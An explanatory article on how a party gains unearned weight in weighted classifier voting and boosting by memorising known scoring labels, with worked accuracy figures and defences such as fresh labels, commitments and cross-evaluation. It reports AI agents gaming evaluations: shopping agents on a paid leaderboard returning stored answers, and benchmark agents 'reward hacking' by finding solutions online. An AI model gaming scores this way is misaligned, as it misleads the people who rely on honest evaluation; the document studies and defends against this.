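# Overfitted submissions in weighted classifier voting: the attack and the defences

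## How classifiers from several parties are combined by weight

Weighted classifier voting merges the predictions of several classifiers into one. A classifier is a rule that takes the description of a case, such as a patient's measurements, and returns a label, such as "long stay" or "short stay". When several organisations have each built one, a combiner can let the classifiers vote on every new case and give more weight to those that did better on examples whose right labels are already known. A classifier is overfitted when it does well on the examples that shaped it and badly on others. Overfitting does extra damage in a weighted vote, because a party that fits its classifier to the examples used to set the weights gets more weight than its predictions on new cases justify. Relevant research is spread across multiparty learning, competition leaderboards, learning theory, robust aggregation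 and mechanism design.

A party is a person, organisation or program that submits a classifier to be combined with others. The shared sample is the set of n labelled examples on which the combiner scores every submission. A classifier's empirical error, e, is the fraction of the shared sample that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is true error minus empirical error, so a classifier that gets 10% of the shared sample and 30% of new examples wrong has a gap of 20 percentage points. Ideally, the combiner would set weights by true error, but it can compute only empirical error.

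With two possible labels, written +1 and −1, the weighted vote on a case x is the sign of

w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the vote of party i's classifier and wᵢ its weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the sign as it was.

### Log-odds and exponential weights

The log-odds weight of a classifier with empirical error e is ln((1−e)/e). A classifier that does no better than a coin flip gets a weight of zero, and one that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite label. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors if the voters err independently, both labels are equally common, and the combiner knows each voter's true error rate. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out these conditions.

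To prove this, suppose the parties in group A vote +1 and those in group B vote −1. Either the truth is +1 and only A is right, or the truth is −1 and only B is right. Because the parties err independently, the probability of these votes in the first case is the product of (1−e) over A and e over B, where e is each party's error rate. In the second case, A and B are swapped. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the product of the odds (1−e)/e over A, divided by the same product over B. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so +1 is the likelier truth exactly when the log-odds weights of A add up to more than those of B. A combiner that always picks the likelier truth has the lowest possible error rate. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the same weights by pairing each pattern of right and wrong votes with its complement.

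When all parties are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to a plain majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this case to justify majority voting over repeated answers from a single language model. If five independent parties each have a 30% error rate, the majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 83.7%. With seven parties, this rises to about 87.4% (own calculations). The gain depends on independence, since five copies of one classifier would still be right only 70% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich make two assumptions about the votes and call only independence truly restrictive, because a combiner can easily estimate from data how common each label is.

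Weighting helps when some parties are more accurate than others. If one party has a 10% error rate and four others have 40% each, a plain majority vote of the five is right about 78.6% of the time. Log-odds weights give the strong party 2.20 and the four weak ones 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the strong party decides every case and the vote is right 90% of the time (own calculations). This is the best possible result, provided the strong party's true error rate is 10%.

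The other common rule comes from online learning, where predictions and outcomes arrive one after another. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm cuts a voter's weight by a fixed factor at each mistake. After n examples the weight is proportional to exp(−ηnₑ), where nₑ is the number of mistakes and a larger η (eta) means a larger cut for each one. Berend and Kontorovich treat this approach separately from their own because the online setting is far more adversarial. The two rules can give quite different weights to parties with the same record. The table compares them for a shared sample of 100 examples and η = 0.1, with both right-hand columns scaled so that a party with 30 errors has a weight of 1 (own calculation).

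| Errors out of 100 | Log-odds weight | Log-odds, relative | Exponential, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.59 | 7.39 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 5.42 | 18.2 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 20.1 |

Exponential weights stay finite for a party with no errors, but a larger η makes them fall very steeply as errors increase. At η = 0.5, a party with 20 errors gets 148 times the weight of one with 30. Log-odds weights rise gently over most of the accuracy range, then grow without bound as accuracy approaches 100%.

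### Why the parties may know the labels

In some systems the combiner cannot keep the scoring labels to itself, because the parties need them to train their classifiers. *ASCII* (Zhou, Xian and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system. In its opening example, a grocery store wants to predict its customers' shopping preferences, and an IT company holds mobile data on the same people. Their datasets contain different features and can be matched by customer ID, but neither party wants to hand its data over. The company can help only if it can train on the store's labels, so every agent (the paper's word for a party) holds the full label vector. The store may send the labels as bare numbers without disclosing what they stand for. This hides the store's purpose, but anyone who has the numbers can still reproduce them.

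ASCII adapts AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that builds a strong classifier from a series of weak ones, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. ASCII spreads the series over several agents, which pass each other an "ignorance score" for each example. The score is high where the models so far have failed. With two agents, A and B, and K possible labels, a round works as follows.

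1. A trains a model on its own features, minimising the number of errors with each example counted in proportion to its ignorance score. In the first round all scores are 1.
2. A computes r̄, the score-weighted share of examples that its model gets right, and gives the model the weight α = log(r̄/(1−r̄)) + log(K−1).
3. A multiplies the score of every example it got wrong by exp(α), leaves the other scores alone, rescales them all to sum to 1, and sends the scores and α to B.
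4. B trains a model on its own features with the new scores and computes a weight for it.
5. B updates the scores in the same way and returns them to A for the next round. With more than two agents, the scores travel along a chain and back to the first.

For two labels, the term log(K−1) is zero and A's formula is the log-odds weight with 1−r̄ in place of e. Suppose A's first model gets 300 of 1,000 examples wrong. Its weight is log(7/3), or about 0.85, so the score of each missed example is multiplied by 7/3, and the 300 missed examples now have the same total score as the other 700 (own calculation). A's model does no better than chance on the rescored sample, and B has to find something that A's features did not contain.

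B's weight is more complicated because it also depends on which examples A missed. With two labels, it is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator covers the examples B got right, and the denominator covers those B missed. Each is the sum of two terms: exp(α) times the total score of the examples A missed, and exp(−α) times the total score of those A got right. In the example above, counting the raised ignorance scores, an example that A missed counts 12.7 times as much in B's weight as one that A got right (own calculation). An agent late in the chain therefore gains the most weight by being right where the others were wrong.

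To classify a new person, each agent runs its own models and adds up their weighted votes. B sends its totals to A, which adds its own and picks the label with the highest sum. B's models never leave B. The exchange stops when a model does no better than random guessing, because its weight is then zero. Zhou and colleagues also offer a stopping rule based on held-back rows but did not use it in their experiments, partly because its results depend on how the data is split.

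On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent half of every picture. After two rounds, accuracy on unseen pictures came close to that of a model trained on whole pictures. However, the agents cooperate in every experiment, and their weights are calculated from the same examples they trained on. Zhou and colleagues note that a model that classifies every sample correctly receives an infinite weight. This matters little when agents cooperate, but the paper does not consider an agent that deliberately seeks such a weight.

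*Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which parties hold different features of the same people. In the standard design, only one "active" party has the labels. The "passive" parties send it the outputs of their local models and receive back gradients, which tell them how to adjust those models. ASCII avoids this constant exchange and lets each party use any kind of model, but it gives every party the labels.

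Multiparty boosting divides the data the other way, by example. *Privacy-preserving boosting* (Gambs, Kégl and Aïmeur, 2007) introduced MultBoost, in which two or more participants build a boosted classifier together while each keeps its own examples. *Scalable and Parallel Boosting with MapReduce* (Palit and Reddy, 2012) describes the participants as computing without knowing one another's data. Classical AdaBoost gives each weak classifier the weight ½ log((1−e)/e), where e is its error on the reweighted examples. This is half the log-odds weight, but the half makes no difference because only the ratios between weights matter. The incentive is therefore the same as in ASCII, but the opportunity is smaller because a party knows the labels of only its own examples.

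Some schemes do not score the classifiers. In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010) have mutually untrusting parties train classifiers locally and combine them through an untrusted curator, with noise added to protect individual records. *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (2016) summarises the combination as an average of the classifiers' parameters. Under a plain average, a party gains nothing by fitting known labels, but a careless party's classifier counts as much as a careful one's. In the example of one strong party and four weak ones, equal votes lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

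### When empirical error is a fair estimate

Everything above depends on using empirical error in place of true error. *Towards Group Learning* (2022), which studies judges who score experts by how often they expect to agree with them, states that the log-odds rule is optimal when it uses the experts' true competences. Whether the shared sample can supply these depends on whether the classifiers are fixed before the parties see it.

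Suppose a party fixes its classifier first and the combiner draws the shared sample afterwards. Mark each example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The marks are then n independent draws, each equal to 1 with probability equal to the true error, and the empirical error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its expected value, gives

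P(true error − empirical error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With 1,000 examples, the chance that a classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most exp(−5), or 0.7%. With seven parties, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most seven times that, or 4.7%. With only 100 examples, the bound for a single party is 61%, which provides almost no assurance (own calculations).

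In practice, honest estimates become useful much sooner than the bound suggests. Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five experts, estimated each expert's accuracy from a limited number of test questions, and used the estimates in the log-odds formula. In one experiment this beat the other rules based on estimates from about 13 questions per expert. In another, with accuracies drawn at random, it needed about 60 questions on average to overtake a cruder rule that weights each expert by estimated accuracy minus one half. A Bayesian variant, which starts from a prior belief about each expert's accuracy, did better than both in the second experiment. With the uniform prior used in the simulations, it gives an expert with k right answers out of m the weight log((1+k)/(1+m−k)), which is always finite. An expert with 100 right out of 100 gets 4.6, more than five times the weight of one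 with 70 right (own calculation).

They also explain that an infinite weight can arise either because there are too few test questions or because an expert really is that good (or that bad). The first becomes rarer as the sample grows, and the second does no harm. These are the only two causes for the experts they consider, who cannot train on the test questions. They call these experts "static", in contrast to AdaBoost's learners, which have access to labelled examples.

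Hoeffding's inequality also requires the classifier to be fixed before its author sees the shared sample, and the attack breaks this condition. If the author has the labels first, the marks are no longer independent draws that equal 1 with probability equal to the true error, because the choice of classifier can depend on those labels. For example, a memorising classifier returns the known label on each example it has seen and an arbitrary answer elsewhere, so every mark is 0 whatever its true error. Increasing the sample size n does not help, because it only reduces error due to chance, and these zeros are not due to chance.

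Honest parties can also break the condition. In *Improved Algorithms for Distributed Boosting*, Cooper and Reyzin spread training data over ten sites and studied DistBoost, an earlier algorithm in which each site trains on its own examples in every round and the sites then vote. Over the rounds, each site's classifiers became so specialised to local examples that they did little better than guessing on the other sites' examples. On one synthetic dataset, with 300 rounds of very simple classifiers, DistBoost had a test error of 46.9%, against 2.5% for AdaBoost on the pooled data. Their alternative, PreWeak, had an error of 2.7%. It lets the sites build their candidate classifiers first, then scores every candidate on the examples of all ten sites. This mostly restores the condition, because the site that built a candidate had never used nine tenths of the examples behind its score. DistBoost's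 failure shows that overfitting can ruin a combined classifier even when nobody intends it, so a combiner who trusts the parties still has reason to care which examples set the weights.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an adversary can do and what it wants. *SoK* (Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in this sense to sort 103 papers on collaborative learning of decision trees, which mainly aim to keep each party's data confidential. In weighted voting, the data may be safe, and the adversary is instead a strategic party, one that chooses its classifier to gain weight, payment or influence, whether or not the combined prediction suffers.

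The strategic party may submit any function from cases to labels as its classifier, unless the combiner restricts the choice, but it cannot alter the shared sample, the other submissions or the scoring. Before submitting, it knows the examples in the shared sample, their labels and the weighting rule. It does not know the labels of the new cases that the combined classifier will have to classify. The combiner itself runs each classifier on the shared sample, counts the errors correctly and applies the rule it announced.

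Extra weight may bring a party more money, if parties are paid according to weight, or more influence over decisions. Any vote carries some influence. In the honest example with five equal parties, one party's vote decides the outcome whenever the other four split two against two, which happens in about 26% of cases (own calculation). A strategic party wants more influence than this without building a better classifier.

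Data poisoning and score misreporting resemble the overfitting attack but need different remedies. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which others learn, for instance by flipping labels, so that honest parties build bad classifiers. In the overfitting attack, the shared sample is accurate and the strategic party scores well by matching its correct labels, so cleaning the data would not help. In score misreporting, a party lies about its score. ASCII leaves room for this because B computes its own model weight from a model that A never sees. A combiner that can rerun the classifier on the shared sample would expose the lie, but rerunning an overfitted classifier would give the same low error.

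## How a party gains weight by fitting the known labels

A strategic party that holds the shared sample can build a memorising classifier without any modelling skill or data of its own. It stores the n examples and their labels in a table. To vote on a case, the classifier returns the stored label if the case is in the table and otherwise flips a coin. Every case in the shared sample is in the table, so the empirical error is 0. On new cases the coin is right half the time, so the true error is 50% and the generalisation gap is 50 percentage points. The threat model allows this classifier because the table and coin flip together form a function from cases to labels.

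### The weight of a memorising classifier

An error of zero makes the log-odds weight infinite, so the combiner must use a finite number instead. The calculations below assume that it counts a perfect record as half a mistake, so measured error is never below 1/(2n). *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions* (Schapire and Singer, 1999) proposed a similar fix for the predictions of decision trees, adding a small constant, typically about 1/n, to the numerator and denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm.

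With 100 shared labels, the error floor is 0.5%, so the memorising classifier gets a weight of ln(0.995/0.005) = ln 199, or 5.29. An honest party with 30% error gets ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The memorising party therefore has the weight of 6.25 honest parties, enough to outvote six that all agree (5.08 in total) but not seven (5.93). Adding 1/n, as Schapire and Singer did, would lower the attacker's weight to 4.62, which still outvotes five (own calculations).

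Suppose seven honest parties, each with a 30% error rate and independent mistakes, vote alongside the memorising party. The honest parties would be right 87.4% of the time on their own, but when the memorising party also votes, the result depends on its coin flip.

- If the coin is right, the vote fails only when all seven honest parties are wrong, which has probability 0.3⁷, or 0.0002. The vote is right 99.98% of the time.
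- If the coin is wrong, the vote succeeds only when all seven honest parties are right, which has probability 0.7⁷, or 0.082.

The two cases are equally likely, so accuracy is ½ × 0.9998 + ½ × 0.0824, or 54.1% (own calculation). A combiner that used only one honest party, picked at random, would be 70% accurate.

The attacker is right on every example in the shared sample, so a combiner that tests the same weighted vote on those examples should expect an accuracy of 99.98%. This test cannot reveal the problem because it uses the labels that the attacker copied.

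The same calculation works for attackers of any strength. The next table shows the attacker's weight in honest votes (its weight divided by 0.85) and the accuracy of the combined vote with seven honest parties (own calculations).

| Attacker's weight in honest votes | Accuracy when the attacker is right | Accuracy when the attacker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 97.1% | 64.7% |
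| 3 to 5 | 99.6% | 32.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 99.98% | 8.2% |
| above 7 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy changes in steps because seven equal votes can only split by a margin of 1, 3, 5 or 7. The overall figure for a particular attacker is the average of the two columns, weighted by how often the attacker is right and wrong on new cases.

In practice, honest parties with a true error of 30% will not all get exactly 30 of 100 examples wrong. With this chance variation, the attacker outweighs all seven honest parties combined in roughly one shared sample out of nine. Adding honest parties weakens the attack but does not remove it. A vote among 21 honest parties would be right 97.4% of the time, but adding one memorising party would lower that to 86.1% (own calculations).

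### Why a larger shared sample does not help

As the sample grows, an honest party's measured error approaches its true error, and its weight settles at 0.85. A memorising party's measured error stays at the floor of 1/(2n), where n is the sample size, so its weight is ln((1 − 1/(2n)) / (1/(2n))) = ln(2n − 1), or roughly ln(2n). This weight rises without limit, by about 0.69 each time the sample doubles.

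With 189 or more shared labels, the attacker outvotes all seven honest parties even when they agree, and the combined prediction is exactly as accurate as the attacker's coin flips. With 1,000 labels, the attacker's weight is 7.60 and it can outvote eight unanimous honest parties; with 10,000, it can outvote eleven. In the larger group of 21, accuracy under attack drops from 86.1% with 100 labels to 77.5% with 1,000 (own calculations). A combiner that responds to poor results by collecting more labels and sharing them with the parties would make the results worse.

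Exponential weights are far more sensitive to sample size. The attacker makes no mistakes and has a relative weight of 1, while an honest party makes 0.3n mistakes and has a weight of exp(−0.3ηn). The attacker's weight is therefore exp(0.3ηn) times an honest party's. With η = 0.1, the attacker outvotes seven honest parties at 65 labels, and the ratio reaches about 20 at 100 labels and about 10 trillion at 1,000. Shrinking η as the sample grows slows this growth but does not stop it. If η is proportional to 1/√n, as it often is in online learning, the exponent still grows in proportion to √n (own calculations).

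With 100 labels and η = 0.1, seven honest parties can still overrule a memorising party under floored log-odds weights, but not under exponential weights. The exponential rule is therefore more dangerous at these settings, even though its weights stay finite without a floor.

### Knowing only some of the labels

A party may know the labels of only part of the shared sample, as in multiparty boosting. Labels can also leak, and a party can sometimes infer them from the scores it receives, as *The Ladder* (2015) showed for competition leaderboards.

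Suppose a party knows a fraction k of the labels and guesses the rest. It gets all the known examples right and half of the others wrong, so its expected measured error is (1 − k)/2 and its log-odds weight is ln((1 + k)/(1 − k)). At k = 0.4 the measured error is 30%, and the guesser has the same weight as an honest party. At higher values of k it has more. The table shows this guesser in a vote with seven honest parties and 100 shared labels, with each measured error set to its expected value (own calculations).

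| Share of labels known | Measured error | Log-odds weight | Unanimous honest parties outvoted | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.41 | 0 | 87.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.10 | 1 | 80.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.20 | 2 | 80.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.94 | 3 | 66.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% (floor) | 5.29 | 6 | 54.1% |

In this example, a guesser with less than 40% of the labels does no harm, because its weight is too small to overturn a majority of seven equal votes. Most of the damage comes near the top of the range, where the weight rises fastest. Going from 90% to 100% raises the weight by 2.35, while going from 0% to 80% raises it by only 2.20. A combiner that withholds even a tenth of the labels therefore removes much of a guesser's influence.

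If two parties each supply half of the shared sample, each knows half of the labels, which is above the 40% mark. With ten equal parties, a guesser would know a tenth of the labels, have a measured error of 45% and get almost no weight. A party with a working model can still gain weight by adding a table of the labels it knows. If its model has 30% error, memorising its own tenth of the labels would lower the measured error to 27% and raise its weight by about 17% (own calculation).

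This mixture of model and table is probably the more likely form of the attack, since it does not require a party to want bad predictions. Suppose a party has a real model with a 30% error rate and also memorises 90% of the labels. It errs on 30% of the remaining tenth, so its measured error is 3%. Its weight is ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, which is enough to outvote four honest parties that agree. On new cases it is right 70% of the time, like every other party. The group is right 99.6% of the time when this party is right and 32.9% of the time when it is wrong (see the table of attacker weights). Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 99.6% + 0.3 × 32.9%, or 79.6%. If the party had submitted only its model, the eight equal votes would have been right 87.4% of the time, with ties settled by a coin. The group loses almost eight percentage points although every party has an equally good model.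 If the party memorises all 100 labels, accuracy falls to 72.5% (own calculations).

If all eight parties have models with a 30% error rate and all memorise the whole sample, their weights are equal again and accuracy returns to 87.4%. However, the weights then no longer indicate which models are better. In the earlier example of one party with a 10% error rate and four with 40%, the weighted vote would become a plain majority vote if every party memorised the sample, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 78.6%. A party that doesn't memorise the sample while the others do loses nearly all its influence, so honest parties have a reason to memorise it too.

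### What zero error does inside boosting

*Boosting Algorithms* (2008) sets out the standard form of AdaBoost, in which each classifier's mistakes also determine which examples count for more in the next round. A classifier that has memorised the shared sample makes no mistakes on it, however the examples are weighted, so its own weight is unbounded in every round and no example gains importance. Later parties then have no mistakes to correct on that sample, although the attacker's classifier may be wrong on half of all new cases.

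*On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) considers a version of AdaBoost that always picks the available classifier with the lowest weighted error, and notes that it would stop at the first iteration if some classifier had zero error. In a multiparty system, the memorising party would then determine the whole prediction. The multiparty algorithm of Zhou and colleagues stops only when a model does no better than guessing, so zero error would not end it. If agent A memorises the labels, the formula for agent B's weight becomes log 0 − log 0, which is undefined. If B memorises them instead, B's weight is infinite (own derivation).

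A floor on measured error lets the loop continue, but the attacker's turn does not change the importance of each example, and the attacker gains another 5.29 in weight each round. Honest parties usually gain less as the rounds go on, because they have to work on examples that their own earlier models got wrong.

An attacker that misses a few examples can cause more trouble than one that misses none. If it gets 3 of 100 wrong, AdaBoost multiplies the importance of those three by 0.97/0.03, about 32, so they count for as much as the other 97 together. The next honest party's weight then depends mainly on those three examples. If its model has 30% error and misses one of the three, it gets a weight of 0.77. If it misses two, it gets 0.07, and if it misses all three, its weight is negative. The chance of missing at least two is about 22% (own calculations), so an honest party can lose its vote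 for reasons that have little to do with its model's quality.

The weight given to a model with a perfect training score depends on the implementation. *adaboost.rs*, the boosting module of the Rust machine-learning library linfa, assigns a weight of 1,000,000 to a model with zero training error and then stops adding models. No realistic sum of log-odds weights comes near that figure, so the perfect model decides every case. *Weight Boosting*, the corresponding module by Dawe, Louppe and colleagues in an older release of the Python library scikit-learn, assigns a weight of 1 and also stops. A memorising classifier that comes first is then the only member of the ensemble, but one that comes after several honest models can be outvoted.

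Neither library is meant for parties that distrust one another. In ordinary use, zero training error usually means the user allowed very flexible base models, and stopping early is a reasonable response. Anyone who reuses such code to combine classifiers from outside parties should check how it handles a perfect score.

### What the strategic party may want

A party may fit the known labels to earn credit, to make the combined prediction worse in general, or to cause errors on inputs of its choosing. It gains weight the same way for all three aims, but its behaviour on new inputs depends on the aim.

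A party gains from extra weight where weight determines payment or standing. If parties share a fee in proportion to their log-odds weights, an honest party among eight with equal weights gets 12.5%. A party that memorises all 100 labels gets 47%, or 74% under exponential weights with η = 0.1 (own calculations). It has no reason to guess on new cases if it has a decent model, and it may want the combined classifier to work well enough for the fees to continue. In a neighbouring field, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in distributed training can substantially inflate its measured contribution without reducing the shared model's accuracy.

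Repeated scoring lets such gains build up. *Fairis* (2026) analyses a rule for collaborative training that adjusts weights according to a fairness measure. In each round, parties whose measure is further than average from the group's value lose weight, and those closer to it gain. A party that always matches the group's value therefore gains weight in every round, even if that value indicates unfairness. The party does not memorise labels, but the rule has the same weakness as scoring on known labels, because a party can reach the rewarded value without having the quality it is meant to measure.

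A party that wants to cause general damage can do more harm than a coin-flipping memoriser by getting most new cases wrong. It can take a real model with a 30% error rate, reverse its answers on new cases, and answer known cases from a table of their labels. It then has a weight of 5.29 but is right on only 30% of new cases, and the accuracy of a vote with seven honest parties falls to 35.8% (own calculation). Without the table, its bad record would give it a negative weight, and the combiner would gain accuracy by reversing its votes.

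*Among Us* (2026) studied malicious models in systems where several language models work on a task together. In some of its examples, a router, which chooses the model that replies, passes a question to a malicious model, and a correct answer becomes wrong. All four kinds of malicious model in the study also performed worse than a benign one when tested alone on ten datasets. Accurate scoring would therefore tend to reduce their influence, but that protection is lost if a bad model gets a good score by memorising the answers.

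Errors on chosen inputs are harder to notice. Suppose a party has an excellent model, with 10% error, and wants the combined classifier to mislabel a chosen 1% of cases, such as all applications from one firm. If it submits a version of its model that mislabels those cases, without memorising the shared sample, it gets about two and a half times the weight of an honest party, and the combined classifier mislabels 35% of the chosen cases. If it also memorises the sample, that figure rises to 92%. Overall accuracy is still about 90%, compared with 87.4% for the seven honest parties alone (own calculations), so a check of overall accuracy would suggest that the party had improved the vote. The shared sample would contain about one of the chosen cases, and the party would have memorised its correct label.

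*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) describes a "cartel" with a similar aim. This small fraction of the classifiers tries to predict a target labelling of its own instead of the truth, and so pull the combined answer towards it. Under equal votes, a cartel needs seven members to outvote six honest parties that agree, but under weighted voting a single party can outvote them by memorising 100 labels.

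A party can also gain unearned weight without intending to. Anyone who trains a very flexible model on the shared sample, such as a decision tree grown until every leaf is pure, will usually reach zero or near-zero error on that sample. If the model's true error is 30%, the accuracy of the vote with seven honest parties drops to 72.5%, the same as with a deliberate memoriser that has the same underlying model. DistBoost's specialised classifiers did comparable harm even though no party was acting strategically.

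Intent matters for penalties, however. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a notice from the community behind a public benchmark for AI agents, distinguishes cheating by the submitter from "reward hacking" by the agent, which most often means that the agent found the solutions on the internet. Cheating leads to the removal of the whole submission, while reward hacking leads to a score of zero on that trial. Both responses remove the unearned score, which is what a combiner needs, and the party's intent affects only what further penalty it should receive.

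### A paid ranking led by stored answers

The company ORO has published an account of this behaviour in its competition for AI shopping agents. The competition runs on Bittensor, an open network where anyone may submit a program and earn tokens. Each agent receives a shopping request, such as a product with certain features under a certain price, and has to find a suitable item in a catalogue. Independent operators run the agents and report their scores, and the network pays participants according to the ranking.

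Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that, within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the ranking. They recognised the test requests and returned stored product identifiers, scoring above 90%. ORO blocked the patterns it knew, but participants found ways to disguise the stored answers. Schilbe blames the design of the competition rather than the participants, who did what the payments encouraged. The test problems were public, and any problem became known to every competitor once the network had used it, so a high score showed memory rather than ability.

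This is the operator's own report, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. The post does not include how many agents cheated or how much they earned. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a technical report partly by the same people, adds that the network now rejects submissions with hard-coded answer tables and tests agents on rotating problems they have not seen. This is consistent with the post but is not independent confirmation. Still, a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own ranking, though it may have reason to exaggerate how well the remedy worked.

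The scores support the same conclusion. On ShoppingBench, the benchmark the network used at the time, Bansal and colleagues cite a success rate of 48.7% for a small open model trained with the best published recipe, and 18.0% for the same model without that training. Their own model reached 42.7% on problems it wasn't trained on. The comparison is rough, because a larger model could do better and the problem sets differ, but the sudden appearance of a group of agents scoring above 90% would have been surprising even without the post. The network has since replaced the benchmark with its own and, according to ORO's *FAQ*, still pays the strongest agents.

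In this case, unlike in weighted voting, the agents choose products instead of labels, and no one combines their answers. Schilbe describes a prize for the top agent. Exponential weights have a similar effect when η is very large, because the party with the fewest errors gets almost all the weight. Under such a rule, a participant with a good but imperfect agent wins nothing if even one competitor has memorised the answers.

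## Keeping the scoring labels hidden

ORO responded to stored answers by testing agents on problems they had not seen. A combiner can protect a weighted vote in the same way by setting the weights from fresh labels, which no party could have known when it submitted its classifier. A party may still memorise the whole shared sample, but that sample contains none of the cases that determine its weight. It can only guess on those cases, so its log-odds weight is close to zero.

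Every party fixes its classifier before seeing the scoring labels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again and the combiner need not guess a party's motives or inspect its code. A party that overfits by accident also loses its unearned weight.

With 100 known labels, one memorising party reduced the accuracy of seven honest parties' combined vote from 87.4% to 54.1%. If the combiner scores the parties on 150 fresh labels, the memorising party's weight usually lies between −0.33 and 0.33, while an honest party's is 0.85. The vote is then right about 87% of the time. The chance that random guessing would earn a weight as high as an honest party's is less than one in a million (own calculations).

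However, fresh labels measure average accuracy, and a party can be accurate on average and still do harm. In the earlier example of a party that targets a chosen 1% of cases, fresh labels would remove only the weight it gained by memorising. The party would keep the influence it earned through real accuracy on all the other cases, so the group would still mislabel 35% of the targeted ones.

### How many fresh labels are enough

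Suppose the combiner wants to tell classifiers with a true error of 30% from memorising ones with 50%, and sets the threshold at 40%. It misjudges a classifier only if the measured error is off by at least ten percentage points in the wrong direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this with n labels is at most exp(−2n × 0.1²), or exp(−0.02n). For a probability of 5%, n = ln(20)/0.02, or 150 labels. *The Ladder* states the inequality for deviations in both directions, which would raise the number to 185, but here only one direction leads to a mistake. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 70 labels would be enough (own calculations).

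With m parties, the chance of at least one mistake is at most m times as large, so the combiner needs ln(20m)/0.02 labels. A tenfold increase in the number of parties adds only 115 labels. The difference in error that the combiner wants to detect affects the number of labels much more, because the distance to the threshold is squared in the formula (own calculations).

| Number of parties | Fresh labels to separate 50% from 30% error | Fresh labels to separate 32% from 30% error |
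|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 8 | 254 | 25,400 |
| 100 | 381 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 496 | 49,500 |

A few hundred fresh labels are therefore enough to detect memorising but far too few to rank competent parties precisely. Weighted voting can tolerate this imprecision. Parties with errors of 30% and 32% should get weights of 0.85 and 0.75, so confusing the two does little damage.

### Where fresh labels can come from

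The simplest source of hidden labels is a reserved set of examples whose labels the combiner never sends out. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the grocery store could withhold some customers' labels from the IT company and score the company's models on those customers. The company would then have fewer labelled customers to train on.

In *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) set weights partly in this way. Federated learning trains a joint model on data that stay with their owners. Here the central server also keeps a small benchmark set. A party's weight depends on how much data it has and on the sum of two losses, which are penalties for giving the right label a low probability. The first is the loss of the party's own model on the benchmark set, and the second is the loss of the joint model on the party's data. The second looks easier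 to manipulate, because a party could relabel its examples to agree with the joint model.

If the parties trust nobody to hold a reserved set, they can score one another. In cross-evaluation, each party runs the other parties' classifiers on its own private examples and reports their errors. A party's own examples do not count towards its own score, so memorising them does not improve that score. However, the scorers are also competitors, and each gains influence by reporting high errors for the others.

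Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, include dishonest voting in their threat model. In each round of their scheme, randomly selected clients propose updates to a joint model, and other clients test the combined update on private data and vote to accept or reject it. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winning side. This rewards agreement with the majority, so it encourages honesty only if most voters are honest. The votes also apply to the whole update rather than setting a weight for each party.

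A combiner that sets weights by cross-evaluation could use the median of the reported errors. With eight parties, each classifier has seven scorers, and up to three of them can lie without moving the median outside the range of the honest reports. Colluding parties gain little even if the combiner uses the average. If one of the seven scorers gives its labels to a party whose classifier guesses at random, that party's expected error falls to 43% and its weight rises to 0.29, about a third of an honest party's (own calculations).

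A commitment makes labels fresh by fixing the order of events.

1. Each party publishes a hash of its classifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint.
2. The combiner reveals the scoring labels, or waits for them to come into existence. A hospital group could score predictions about the patients it admits next month.
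3. Each party hands over its classifier. The combiner checks it against the hash and scores it.

After the reveal, anyone can recompute the scores, so the parties don't have to trust the combiner's figures. The combiner can also publish a hash of the labels in advance, with a random string added to prevent guessing, to show that it did not change them to favour someone. The committed file has to contain everything the classifier uses, because if the classifier queries its owner's server for each answer, the owner can change its behaviour after the commitment.

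Some parties will not hand over their models. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the IT company's models never leave the company, so it could earn a high weight with one model and vote with another. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle prevent this, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A party could prove that its answers on the scoring examples, and later its votes on new cases, came from the model that matches the published hash. Larger models require more computation to produce such a proof.

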